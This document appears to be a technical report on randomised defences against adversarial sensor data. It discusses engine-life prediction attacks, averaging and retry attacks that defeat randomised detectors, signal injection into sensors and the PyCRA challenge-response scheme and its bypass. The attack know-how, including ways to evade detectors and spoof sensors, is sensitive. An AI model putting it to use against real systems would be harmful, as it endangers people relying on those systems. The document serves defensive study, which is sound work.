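# Randomisation techniques for detecting adversarial data in sensor-based prediction systems

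## Sensor readings, adversarial data and random checks

A sensor-based prediction system uses physical measurements to estimate something, such as how long an engine will last, what is in the road ahead, or what state a power grid is in. The part that makes the estimate is the predictor, which may be a neural network, a forecasting formula or a classical state estimator. Adversarial data are readings that someone has altered on purpose to make the predictor wrong. A detector is meant to catch them before anyone acts on the prediction. A randomised detector bases part of its check on a random choice that the attacker cannot foresee. Engineers have randomised many parts of these systems, from the pulse that a radar sends out to the selection of the model that processes the result.

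A machine prognostics system uses temperature, pressure and speed readings to estimate a machine's remaining useful life, which is the number of operating cycles left before it fails. If the estimate for an aircraft engine is too low, a healthy engine may be sent for unnecessary maintenance, and if it is too high, a failing engine may keep flying.

### One reading, from turbine to prediction

To measure the temperature at the outlet of a jet engine's low-pressure turbine, for example, a transducer such as a thermocouple turns heat into a small voltage. A wire carries the voltage to an analogue-to-digital converter, which samples it and outputs a number. A microcontroller puts the number into a message, and a data bus or wireless network carries the message to a computer near the machine. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque,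 2020) describes a layout in which this nearby computer cleans the data and runs the predictor, while a cloud service retrains the predictor on new data and sends it back. Just before the prediction, software rescales the number and combines it with others into a window, such as a table of 24 quantities over the last 50 cycles.

An attacker can enter this path at the physical signal, the wire, the message or the model's input.

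Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal. A crude example is holding a flame to a temperature sensor, which then accurately measures the flame's heat rather than the temperature it is meant to monitor. Other attacks use channels that the sensor was not designed to respond to. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) surveys many of these. For example, sound at an accelerometer's resonant frequency can corrupt its output, and infrared light can reach a camera meant to record only visible light. The acoustic attacks work even on single-chip sensors with digital output.

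The wire between sensor and converter can act as an antenna. The attacker transmits at high frequency, and the converter's slightly non-linear amplifiers turn the transmission into something that looks like a measurement. If the output contains even a small term a₂v², where v is the input voltage, then a sine wave of amplitude V adds a constant offset of a₂V²/2, because the square of a sine averages one half. The attacker can vary V slowly to add a plausible waveform to the genuine one. In the survey's most serious example, Foo Kune and colleagues showed that low-power signals could make implanted cardiac devices withhold pacing or deliver defibrillation shocks.

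Once the reading is a number in a message, an attacker can overwrite it (false data injection) or replace it with old genuine readings (a replay attack). Mode and Hoque cite a US government alert that someone with access to certain aircraft could attach a device to the data bus to record traffic and inject false values. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that cryptography has mostly solved this problem for communication between digital devices. However, a signature only certifies that the number has not changed since the microcontroller signed it, and nothing authenticates the earlier step in which the sensor converts heat into voltage.

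The last entry point is the finished window at the model's input, where most research on adversarial machine learning starts. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can write directly to the model's input features. For the engine, this means controlling a whole table of values at once. An attacker on the data bus may have that control, but one who points a loudspeaker at a single accelerometer does not.

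### Small changes to engine readings

*Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, a 2020 Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society conference paper by Zhou, Canady and colleagues, measures what such an attacker can do. They used C-MAPSS, a popular NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines that degrade until they fail. They trained versions of an LSTM, a recurrent neural network suited to sequences, for three tasks: telling whether an engine had 15 cycles or fewer left, classifying its phase as steady, degrading or critical, and estimating its remaining life as a number.

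The attacker in the study knew the predictor completely. It could change the 21 sensor readings in each window, by between 1% and 10% of each reading's range, but not the three control settings. Within that budget the attack solves an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to D(x, x′) < ε

Here x is the genuine window, x′ the altered one, y the right answer, f the predictor, L a measure of its error, D the size of the change and ε the largest change allowed. The gradient of L gives, for each reading, the direction of change that increases the error. The attack, projected gradient descent, moves all the readings a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats, in this case 50 times. The resulting x′ is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model errs. An example is a window from a failing engine, shifted by 2% so that the model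 predicts that the engine is sound.

The table sets the plain predictor beside a partly randomised one. The ranges cover three settings of the randomised version.

| Largest change to a reading | Failure-state accuracy, plain | Failure-state accuracy, randomised | Mean life error in cycles, plain | Mean life error in cycles, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.6% | 86.0–88.2% | 13.4 | 19.7–21.1 |
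| 2% | 55.9% | 81.7–86.0% | 47.1 | 26.0–27.9 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 65.6–67.7% | 73.1 | 37.9–43.6 |

An accuracy of 2.2% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, as one would expect from an attack that steers the model towards the wrong answer rather than adding random error. The attack also raised estimates of remaining engine life more easily than it lowered them. The error reached 75.3 cycles when the attacker tried to raise the estimate and 58.2 when the attacker tried to lower it. Overestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a worn engine look fit.

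The randomised version sets a random share of the readings to zero (30, 40 or 50% in the experiments), uses a second network to fill the gaps, and predicts from the reconstruction. It does this ten times, choosing new readings to drop each time, and combines half of the ten outputs. Sensors in the same part of the engine whose readings move together get higher drop rates, on the assumption that an attacker would probably push them in the same direction. The predictor in this version also trained on data with added Gaussian noise. Against 2% changes, random dropping was enough without noise training, and kept the error in predicted life between 23.5 and 25.6 cycles. Against 10% changes, dropping alone left an error of 59 to 66 cycles, so noise training was needed as well. Noise training alone gave an error of 100.6 cycles at 10%, worse than no defence.

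The defence makes predictions on clean data less accurate, raising the error in predicted life by about half. On the three-phase task it barely helped, with accuracy of 60 to 62% under the strongest attack, against 58% for the plain model. Zhou and colleagues do not describe an averaging attack, which is optimised to succeed on average over the defence's random draws, so the figures for the randomised version probably overstate its robustness.

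### Resisting an attack and flagging one

A more important limitation for this report is that the randomised model always outputs a prediction and never raises an alarm. An engineer who receives a life estimate that is 40 cycles off has no sign that anything is wrong. The model is more robust, meaning that its predictions stay closer to the truth under attack, but it does not detect adversarial inputs. Detection means deciding that an input is adversarial and acting on that decision, as when a monitor withholds a suspicious life estimate and calls a human planner. The same randomisation could perhaps support detection too. Zhou and colleagues combine the outputs into one answer, but ten predictions from ten random draws will sometimes disagree, and a detector could treat wide disagreement as a warning.

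*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor that flags suspect predictions on the same engine data. It relies on the fact that a machine's remaining life never rises, and that it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If the predictor gave an engine 80 cycles ten cycles ago, it should now give about 70, so an estimate of 110 is 40 too high. When the gap exceeds a threshold, the monitor passes the case to a person.

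That gap is similar to a residual, the difference between a sensor reading and the value a model of the system calculates for it. If a sensor gives 640 degrees and the engine model gives 610, the residual is 30 degrees. Most detectors in control engineering compute a residual or something similar, and the ConfGuard monitor applies the idea one step later, to the prediction.

A detector has two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it lets through. The ConfGuard monitor flagged 2.7% of clean windows and missed 5.7% of adversarial inputs in one standard attack on healthy engines. Most of the missed changes were too small to alter the decision, so only 0.6% of healthy windows led to needless maintenance orders.

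### What a random draw adds to a fixed check

Miss rates against a standard attack can be badly misleading, and *ConfGuard* provides a clear example. One of the alternatives that Arunkumar and colleagues tested was a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a window lies from normal ones, allowing for how the sensors vary together. Against a fixed attack, it flagged every altered window and only 1.9% of clean ones.

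In the next test, the attacker knew the detector's threshold τ. It searched for the change δ that moved the prediction furthest, |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, while keeping the detector's score s(x + δ) at or below τ. It found an undetected change for all 1,000 healthy windows tested and shifted the prediction by a median of 54.1 cycles. For 50.4% of the windows, it could lower the estimate enough to trigger immediate maintenance. Adversarial training, which trains the predictor on attacks to harden it, was also vulnerable. The attack's success rate rose from 3.7% to 48.5% when the attacker optimised against the hardened model.

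A fixed check always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker with a copy of the check can adjust an input offline until it passes, then use that input with confidence. Even an inexact copy may be enough, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning they succeed on models other than the one they were built against. Mode and Hoque built examples against a convolutional network and fed them to a recurrent one, whose error rose from 5.77 to 24.12. Attacking the recurrent network directly raised its error by 446%, to about 31.5, so the transferred examples produced most of the increase that the direct attack did.

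An attacker can copy a randomised check and run it a million times offline, but cannot know in advance which random draws the detector will make. The best it can do is find an input that passes under most draws. Suppose an input passes under 70% of them. A detector that makes ten independent draws, and flags the input if any one fails, lets it through with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the attacker can raise the 70% to 99%, the same detector lets the input through about 90% of the time. The value of the randomness therefore depends on whether there are inputs that pass nearly every draw and still do harm, which varies greatly between methods. A genuine reading that fails 1% of draws will also set off this detector about one time in ten.

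A fixed monitor can also limit an attacker who rehearses against it. The ConfGuard monitor is fixed, and the attacker in the test knew its threshold, yet in a single step that attacker could force needless maintenance on only 4.6% of healthy windows. The threshold limits the harm directly, because a prediction that moves too far from the engine's own history triggers the monitor. But the limit applies to each step separately, so an attacker who made many small changes and let each one become part of the history kept most of its ability to force needless maintenance.

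### Secret keys and public designs

A random check relies on keeping its random number secret. The second of Auguste Kerckhoffs's six principles for military ciphers, published in 1883, was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. In the principle's modern form, the security of a system must lie in the choice of its key alone, and its designers should treat everything else as public (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Every secret can leak, so there should be few of them and they should be easy to replace. A maintenance company can draw a new random number in a microsecond, but it cannot redesign the detector on a thousand engines each time an employee leaves.

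Researchers disagree on whether random checks are a form of security through obscurity. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes randomisation as a popular way to add obscurity. Its examples include a 2006 proposal by Barreno and colleagues to place a classifier's boundary partly at random, and a 2008 system in which Biggio and colleagues randomly reweighted a set of classifiers on every iteration. Carlini and colleagues argue instead that randomness the defender draws fresh for each input is a legitimate secret, provided that its distribution is public. They also require that the defender can replace the secret easily and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A single random vector that the defender always adds to a model's output fails the second condition, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the expected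 output from the observed one.

Whether a system makes a new random choice for each check or reuses one secret choice seems to settle most of this dispute. The randomised version of Anagram, a detector of malicious network traffic, used a secret mask to decide how to divide each packet for checking, and the mask was the same for every packet. According to *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014), an adversary who could send inputs of its choice for a short time could recover the mask, and evasion then became easier than against the version with no randomness.

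Fixed secrets can still limit the damage from an attack. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, propose a classifier with a public algorithm and a secret key, and they claim protection only against attackers who lack the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes networks that carry different keys. An attacker who obtains one unit can still build adversarial examples for it by watching its inputs and outputs, but those examples do not transfer to a unit with another key. However, a separate key for every unit is impractical in products that sell for a few dollars.

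### Where the random choice can go

A designer can put the random choice at five places, given here in the order of the data path.

1. A sensor that sends out its own signal, such as a radar, can vary or interrupt that signal at random, so that an attacker's prepared echo does not match it.
2. A controller can add a watermark, a small secret random signal, to its commands, so that genuine readings must carry its effect and old recordings do not.
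3. An operator can change the settings of the plant itself, such as the electrical properties of lines in a power grid, so that false measurements computed for the old settings no longer fit.
4. Software can add noise to the readings, or drop, resample or shift some of them, and then check whether the prediction moves more than it would for genuine data.
5. The system can pick the predictor or the detector at random from a pool, so that the attacker does not know which model the altered readings will meet.

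## How an attacker who knows the defence can answer randomness

A random choice protects the predictor only while the attacker does not know its outcome, wherever in the system the choice is made. The protection therefore depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence and on whether the attacker learns the outcome before or after committing to an altered reading.

### Four levels of knowledge

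An unaware attacker does not know that there is a detector. An example is someone who overwrites temperatures on an aircraft's data bus without suspecting that software checks them. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this attacker and call defending against one "an absolute bare-minimum". Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this attacker in a 2017 paper only to show that some defences failed even against a weak opponent, and they have since discouraged others from citing that paper to support tests against unaware attackers.

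An informed attacker knows the design, the thresholds and the probability of each possible draw, but not which draw will occur. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes an attacker with full access to the network and its defence who knows only the distribution of the randomness. Designers should assume that an attacker knows at least this much.

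A reacting attacker also sees each random draw in time to change the reading. A predicting attacker knows every draw in advance, perhaps because they stole the random number generator's seed or because the generator is weak. This attacker can therefore rehearse offline as effectively as against a fixed detector.

### The same question in the theory of algorithms

Computer scientists drew similar distinctions for online algorithms, which must handle each request before seeing the next. The standard example is paging, in which a computer has room for k pages of data in fast memory. When a program requests a page that is not there (a page fault), the computer must fetch it and remove another. Theorists compare the number of faults with the minimum possible if all the requests were known in advance. An adversary who knows a fixed rule for removing pages can keep requesting the page that was just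 removed, so no fixed rule can guarantee fewer than k times that minimum.

Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, defined three adversaries to test whether random choices help. The oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must fix every request before the algorithm starts. Random choices help a great deal against this adversary. Albers (2003), in *Online algorithms*, describes a method that evicts a random page from among those not requested recently. If the cache holds k pages, the expected number of faults is at most 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) times the ideal number. For k = 100 that is about 10 times, compared with 100 for the best fixed rule.

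The adaptive online adversary sees the algorithm's earlier answers before making each request. It can therefore request whichever page the algorithm has just evicted, so random eviction can no longer guarantee a ratio better than k. The adaptive offline adversary sees the same answers, but theorists compare the algorithm's performance with the best the adversary could have achieved in hindsight. Randomness doesn't help against this adversary, because a deterministic algorithm can achieve any ratio that a randomised one can. The proof treats the problem as a game. If the adversary has a strategy that wins whatever the algorithm answers, it beats every deterministic algorithm and hence every random mixture of them. If it has no such strategy, some deterministic algorithm can always avoid losing.

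The match with attackers on sensors is loose, partly because a spoofer's costs are equipment and the risk of discovery rather than page faults.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Closest adversary in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Nothing about the detector | None, since all three know the algorithm |
| Informed | The design and the odds of each draw | Oblivious |
| Reacting | Also the draw now in force | Adaptive online, if draws stay in force |
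| Predicting | Every future draw | Adaptive offline, in that randomness is no help |

The condition in the third row is important in practice. An adaptive adversary only ever sees past draws, and in paging a past draw still matters because the evicted page is still missing. Similarly, if a grid operator keeps a random set of line settings for an hour and an attacker can measure them in ten minutes, the attacker has fifty minutes in which to use them. A detector that makes an independent draw for each reading gives away much less, because the last draw says nothing about the next. (Confusingly, an "adaptive attacker" in machine learning is one who has designed the attack around the defence, and who may never see a draw at all.)

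### Averaging over the draws

An informed attacker can look for a single change that works under as many draws as possible. The averaging attack, or expectation over transformation, turns this into an optimisation:

maximise E_r[L(f(x + d; r))] over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the genuine input, d the change, r the random draw, f(x + d; r) the prediction under that draw, L the error and ε the largest change allowed. E_r means the average over all draws, weighted by their probabilities.

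The attacker usually cannot compute that average exactly but can estimate its gradient, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E_r[L(f(x + d; r))] ≈ (1/m) Σ ∇L(f(x + d; rᵢ)), for i = 1 to m

At each step, the attacker makes m new random draws on a private copy of the defence and averages the resulting gradients. The rest is ordinary projected gradient descent, as in the attack on the engine readings. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of m, so averaging 100 draws gives an estimate ten times as precise as a single draw. An attack that uses one draw per step may fail because its gradients are too noisy, which can make a weak defence look strong.

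The method comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), which used it to handle random changes in viewing conditions. Adversarial images often stopped working when photographed from a new angle or in different light, so the attack averaged over simulated angles, lighting and camera noise. Across 1,000 images, each tested under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer 96.4% of the time on average. The team also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. An attacker can average over a defender's random draws in the same way.

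If the system has a detector, the attacker must fool the predictor without being detected. One way is to choose d to maximise E_r[L(f(x + d; r))] − λE_r[s(x + d; r)], where s is the detector's suspicion score and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection.

Defenders can make averaging harder by widening the randomness. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally called for a larger change to the image, which is easier to notice. An attacker who has no copy of the model, and must average the outputs of the real one, also needs more queries. If the noise is independent, doubling its spread quadruples the number of queries needed for the same precision. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attack that averaged outputs in this way reached success rates of almost 80% and 70% against earlier random defences. It did worse against the paper's own method,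 which multiplies the model's outputs by a random factor, and worse still when that factor varied more widely. However, averaging removes only the random part of a disturbance. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this point to argue for a deterministic defence, which consistently shifts the outputs in a misleading direction that averaging cannot cancel.

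A randomised defence can withstand an averaging attack and still be vulnerable. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one, and built one that kept 55% accuracy under an averaging attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack had missed adversarial examples. Suppose a system picks one of two classifiers by coin toss. Moving the input 1 unit east fools the first, moving it 1 unit north fools the second, and the attacker can move it up to 1.2 units in total. Moving it east works half the time. But an averaging attack follows the average gradient, which points north-east, and 1.2 units in that direction is only 0.85 east and 0.85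 north, which fools neither classifier.

Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote an attack that goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change to the input only if their average accuracy does not rise. Against this attack, the randomised classifier did worse than a single adversarially trained model. An evaluator should therefore measure the share of random draws under which an adversarial input succeeds, and try several ways of raising that share.

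### Reacting to the draw

An attacker who sees the draw first does not need to compromise. In the coin-toss example, someone who knows which classifier came up can push east or north accordingly and succeed every time instead of half the time. More generally, let h(x + d; r) be 1 if the altered reading deceives the predictor and escapes the detector under draw r, and 0 otherwise. Then

max_d E_r[h(x + d; r)] ≤ E_r[max_d h(x + d; r)]

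The left side is the best success rate for an attacker who must choose d before the draw, and the right side is the rate for one who chooses d afterwards. Unpredictability lowers the attacker's success rate only by the difference between the two.

Whether an attacker can react to a random draw depends on where the draw is visible. If the detector's processor makes the draw after the reading has arrived, the attacker can no longer change that reading. But anyone with a receiver can detect a random radar pulse, so the defence relies on physical limits to how quickly the attacker can respond.

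### Retrying until a lucky draw

Suppose that an altered reading gets through with probability p, and that the attacker can submit it n times, meeting an independent draw each time. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Success becomes more likely than not after 14 tries. The ten-draw detector described earlier let through about 3% of inputs that pass 70% of single draws. If an attacker resubmitted such an input 50 times, the detector would let at least one through about 76% of the time.

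An attacker can submit the same input repeatedly until a randomised defence gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They tested randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. For each test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, grouped them into votes of different sizes, and compared the results with a version that used the same noise every time. As the number of tries rose, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one at every vote size, including the 100 copies used in the original design. The attacker only had to check the returned label after each try, without optimising anything in between.

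Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness where they can if attackers have full access to the model. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, by contrast, propose drawing the detector at random for each input. They argue that attackers can rehearse offline against a fixed detector, and that even if it catches 99.9% of attacks, a few thousand attempts will turn up some that pass.

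An attacker can rehearse against a fixed detector without raising any alarms, and is certain to succeed eventually. Against a random detector, the attacker has to retry on the live system, where every failure can raise an alarm. With p = 5%, the attacker sets off 19 alarms on average before the first success. The randomness exposes the attacker if someone acts on those alarms. If nobody does, Lucas and colleagues are right and the randomness has made things worse.

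Locking out a source after three alarms cuts the attacker's chance of success from 92% to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But a plant cannot easily ignore its only pressure sensor, and an attacker might trigger a lockout on purpose to deprive the operator of readings. Switching to a backup sensor or sending someone to check may be more practical.

The time and physical effort each attempt takes also limit n. A program can submit 50 images to an online classifier in seconds, whereas someone spoofing a sensor may have to stay within range with a transmitter for every attempt. If an engine monitor makes one prediction per flight, an attacker needs 50 flights to make 50 attempts.

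The formula also holds only if p is the same for every try. Suppose one altered input in twenty passes under all draws and the rest pass under none. The average pass rate is still 5%, but repeating one input 50 times works no better than trying it once.

### Learning the secret

An attacker can also infer what is hidden by watching how the system behaves. Querying recovers a fixed random vector added to a model's output, or Anagram's fixed mask, in this way. Fresh draws keep the next draw secret, but an attacker may still learn the quantity the randomness was meant to obscure.

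*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defence that disguises a classifier's scores so that an attacker sending queries cannot tell whether the attack is making progress. A randomised variant returns either a high or a low version of the score, each with a set probability. An attacker who knows this can repeat the same input until both versions have appeared, then keep the higher one, which always rises when the true score rises. Following that value defeats the defence with only about five times as many queries. The paper therefore favours a deterministic version.

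Attackers can also learn a fixed disturbance by training on it. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) studies an attacker who uses a chip's power consumption to infer what image a neural network on the chip is processing. The defence perturbs the power data by a fixed, public rule. At the strongest setting, one attacking model identified 45.5% of images when trained on unperturbed data, and 56.5% after retraining on data perturbed by the same rule. The paper suggests that a fresh, secret pattern for each inference would be more likely to resist such retraining, since the attacker would have no fixed pattern to learn.

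### Commit before the draw

The inequality for the reacting attacker implies that a random check is useful only if the attacker must commit to the altered reading before the draw and no single harmful reading succeeds on most draws. Randomness stops helping if the attacker can choose the change after seeing the draw, or has one change that works under nearly every draw and so has no need to see it.

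Good secrecy and timing can secure the first condition. The second depends on how attacks carry over from one draw to another, which is harder to control. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked this out exactly for a random choice between two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier err, and let q be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but has no single change that fools both. Randomising beats using the better classifier alone only if q is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mix is then an even coin toss, with an error rate under attack of

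½(η₁ + η₂ − q)

Let q be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool each of two classifiers separately, but not both with the same perturbation. If each classifier fails on 40% of inputs and q is 30%, choosing between them by coin toss reduces the error rate from 40% to 25%. If q is only 5%, the error rate falls to 37.5%, which is hardly worth the trouble. Adversarial examples tend to transfer between models, so q is usually small in practice. If one classifier is much weaker than the other, randomising may be no better than using the stronger one alone. With failure rates of 20% and 60%, q would have to exceed 40% for randomising to help, but it cannot exceed 20%.

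"Most draws" is also a lenient limit when the attacker can retry. To keep the total chance of success over 50 tries below 1%, each try must succeed less than about 0.02% of the time. A detector that flags a reading if it fails any of several independent draws can reach that level with 13 draws per reading, provided that no harmful reading has more than a 50% chance of passing each draw. If the attacker can find a reading with a 99% chance of passing each draw, the detector needs about 850 draws. With that many, a genuine reading with a 0.1% chance of failing each draw would be flagged more often than not.

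## Randomising how a sensor probes or is powered

Active sensors measure the world by sending out a signal. They include radar, ultrasonic rangefinders, LiDAR (which times reflected laser pulses) and many of the magnetic sensors that measure wheel speed. An attacker can observe any randomness in that signal, as with the random radar pulse in the previous section, so randomising it works as a defence only if the attacker is too slow to react.

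### Silencing the probe at random

Yasser Shoukry and colleagues introduced one such defence, PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), in 2015. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) extends it and describes it in full. The paper's main example is the sensor that measures wheel speed for a car's antilock brakes. The sensor emits a magnetic field, the teeth of a metal ring on the wheel disturb it, and the frequency of the disturbance gives the speed. In a simulation of a car braking on ice, a false signal made one rear wheel seem slower than it was, and the car skidded off the road.

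The ring has no power source, so it returns a signal only while the sensor is emitting one. PyCRA exploits this by multiplying the normal probe A(t) by a random switch u(t):

B(t) = u(t)A(t), where u(t) is 0 or 1

At a random moment, the sensor sets u to 0 and checks whether a signal still comes back. If so, something other than the ring is producing it, and the sensor raises an alarm. The check must finish within milliseconds so that it does not disturb the brakes.

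A crude attacker who transmits all the time fails the first check. An attacker who knows about PyCRA will listen for the silence and stop transmitting, but cannot stop instantly, because the current in a coil takes time to die away. Nor can the attacker stop in advance, because the silence comes at a random moment. Shoukry and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a minimum physical delay, τ, but unlimited computing power. They also assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the sensor, its software or the object it measures.

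The sensor has a delay of its own, which may be longer than the attacker's. In one of their examples the attacker's signal vanished 2 milliseconds after the silence began, while the sensor's own signal took 30. A test for any remaining signal would be useless here, since there would be one with or without an attack. So the full version of PyCRA uses a model of the sensor's electronics to predict how the signal should fade. It subtracts the prediction ŷ from the measurement y to get the residual z, and averages the square over the T samples of the silence:

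g = (1/T) Σ z²

If g exceeds a threshold set from the sensor's normal noise, the sensor raises an alarm. With no attack and Gaussian noise, the sum of squares follows a chi-squared distribution, so engineers call this a chi-squared detector. In the example, g crossed the threshold during the 2 milliseconds in which the attacker was still shutting down. The test depends on an accurate model, but the sensor's signal drifts away from the prediction as the sensor ages or warms up. The designer then has to recalibrate the model or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold makes attacks harder to detect.

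Shoukry and colleagues tested the detector on the toothed ring of a Mazda RX7, using a motor to turn the ring and a second coil to produce the attack signal. In more than 30 experiments, a sensor taking 10,000 samples a second could reliably tell an attack from normal operation if the attacker needed 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 samples a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. At both rates, the false signal had to last for roughly three to seven samples. The team also surveyed commercial coils powerful enough for the attack and found that all had delays well above 200 microseconds.

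Their other test was whether an RFID reader, which reads an access card through a magnetic field, could detect an eavesdropper. A listening antenna draws a little energy from the field, which changes how the field responds when the reader switches off and on. They set the threshold so that a card alone would not trigger it, then recorded for over an hour with the antenna at various distances. The reader detected the eavesdropper every time the antenna was close enough to pick up the exchange. This is an impressive result for detecting eavesdroppers, but it doesn't show whether the reader could detect a false card signal.

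### Making the end of the silence hard to see

The attacker also has to know when to start again, because transmitting before the silence ends reveals the attack. PyCRA makes the end of the silence harder to detect with what Shoukry and colleagues call a confusion phase. After the silence, the probe resumes at 1/β of its normal strength for a random time, then returns to full strength.

An attacker can detect a weak signal hidden by noise only by averaging over time. By the same square-root rule that applies to averaging attacks, a signal β times weaker takes β² times as long to detect with the same confidence. If the probe returns at a third of its original strength, the attacker needs nine times as long to be equally sure that it is back. In the meantime, the sensor gets weaker but genuine readings.

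An impatient attacker can guess when to restart, accepting a probability α of restarting too early on each challenge. The chance of exposure over K challenges is then at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. This is the retry formula from the previous section with the roles reversed. If α is 1%, the chance of exposure over 100 challenges is at least 63%.

### The sampling-rate objection

A digital sensor measures only at intervals, so it misses a false signal that disappears between two samples. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) used this to defeat PyCRA completely. They built its check into a medical drop counter and bypassed it with a cheap microcontroller and a few crude electrical parts. A summary of the paper on the website of a security group at KAIST, the authors' university, describes the counter as an infrared sensor on an infusion pump. It gives the attacker's delay as 2.8 microseconds,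 shorter than the 5 microseconds between samples at the fastest rate Shoukry and colleagues had mentioned.

Suppose an attacker needs 50 microseconds to stop transmitting. A sensor that samples every 10 microseconds gets about five samples of the false signal. A sensor that samples every 100 microseconds gets one or none. If the silence begins at a random point between samples, the chance of getting at least one is

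P = min(1, τ/T)

where τ is the attacker's delay and T is now the time between samples. In this case P is about half.

Catching the attacker on half of all challenges would be enough, since only one attacker in a thousand would survive ten of them. But that rate depends on each silence starting at a random point between samples. If one clock controls both the probe and the sampling, which is the simplest way to build a digital sensor, every silence may start on a tick, with the next sample a full 100 microseconds later, and the attacker would then escape every time. A designer could fix this by timing the silences more finely than the samples, but a single sample would still have to stand out from the noise to reveal the attacker, and the wheel sensor needed several samples.

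The attacker can also gain time by reacting as soon as the probe begins to fall, before it reaches zero. The confusion phase doesn't prevent this, because the probe falls from full strength, when it is easiest to see.

Shin and colleagues concluded that there was no robust, general defence against spoofing of active sensors. But I don't think the two sets of results conflict, because the hardware was so different.

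A magnetic coil takes hundreds of microseconds to stop emitting, while an infrared diode takes only a few. At 200,000 samples a second, three to seven samples span 15 to 35 microseconds, which is short enough to detect the coil but far too long to detect the diode. PyCRA therefore suits sensors whose signal is inherently slow to fake, and its designer has to know the fastest hardware an attacker could use. Shoukry and colleagues expected detection to get worse as that hardware improved. For other sensors, the KAIST summary lists two remedies: measuring the same quantity with several types of sensor, or shielding the whole path from outside signals.

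### What the sensor misses while it is silent

The sensor cannot measure the wheel during a silence. If it falls silent ten times a second for 0.7 milliseconds each time, it loses 0.7% of its measuring time. More frequent challenges catch an attacker sooner but increase this loss in proportion. A brake controller could keep using the last measured speed during each silence, because a wheel can hardly change speed in under a millisecond. However, if an attack had already begun, that speed would be false.

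Shoukry and colleagues tried to recover the true speed during an attack. A spoofed wheel sensor receives two frequencies, one from the ring and one from the attacker, which are at first indistinguishable. When the probe stops, the ring's frequency fades as the model predicts, while the attacker's persists. PyCRA calculates a residual for each frequency, discards the frequencies that persist, and takes the speed from what remains. This also worked against an attacker who cancelled the ring's signal and substituted another. The cancellation lagged when the probe came back on, so the true frequency was briefly detectable.

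Recovery needs a much slower attacker than detection does. In more than 90 experiments, the false signal usually had to linger for 10 to 15 milliseconds before PyCRA could identify its frequency accurately, about twenty times as long as for detection at the lower sampling rate. An attacker who stops within one millisecond would be detected, but the sensor couldn't determine which speed is right. Recovery also needs longer silences. Ten silences a second, each lasting 15 milliseconds, would stop the sensor from measuring for 15% of the time, and each would hide a whole tooth of the test ring, which passed 71 teeth a second.

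### Switching a sensor's power in secret

A thermometer sends out no probing signal that could be switched off, so PyCRA cannot protect it. In 2020 Youqian Zhang and Kasper Rasmussen proposed switching the sensor itself on and off. Zhang (2022) describes this in detail in *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems*. The method is meant to detect attackers who use radio waves to add a false voltage to the wire between a sensor and its converter. While the sensor is off, that wire should carry a constant, known voltage, so any disturbance must have come from outside.

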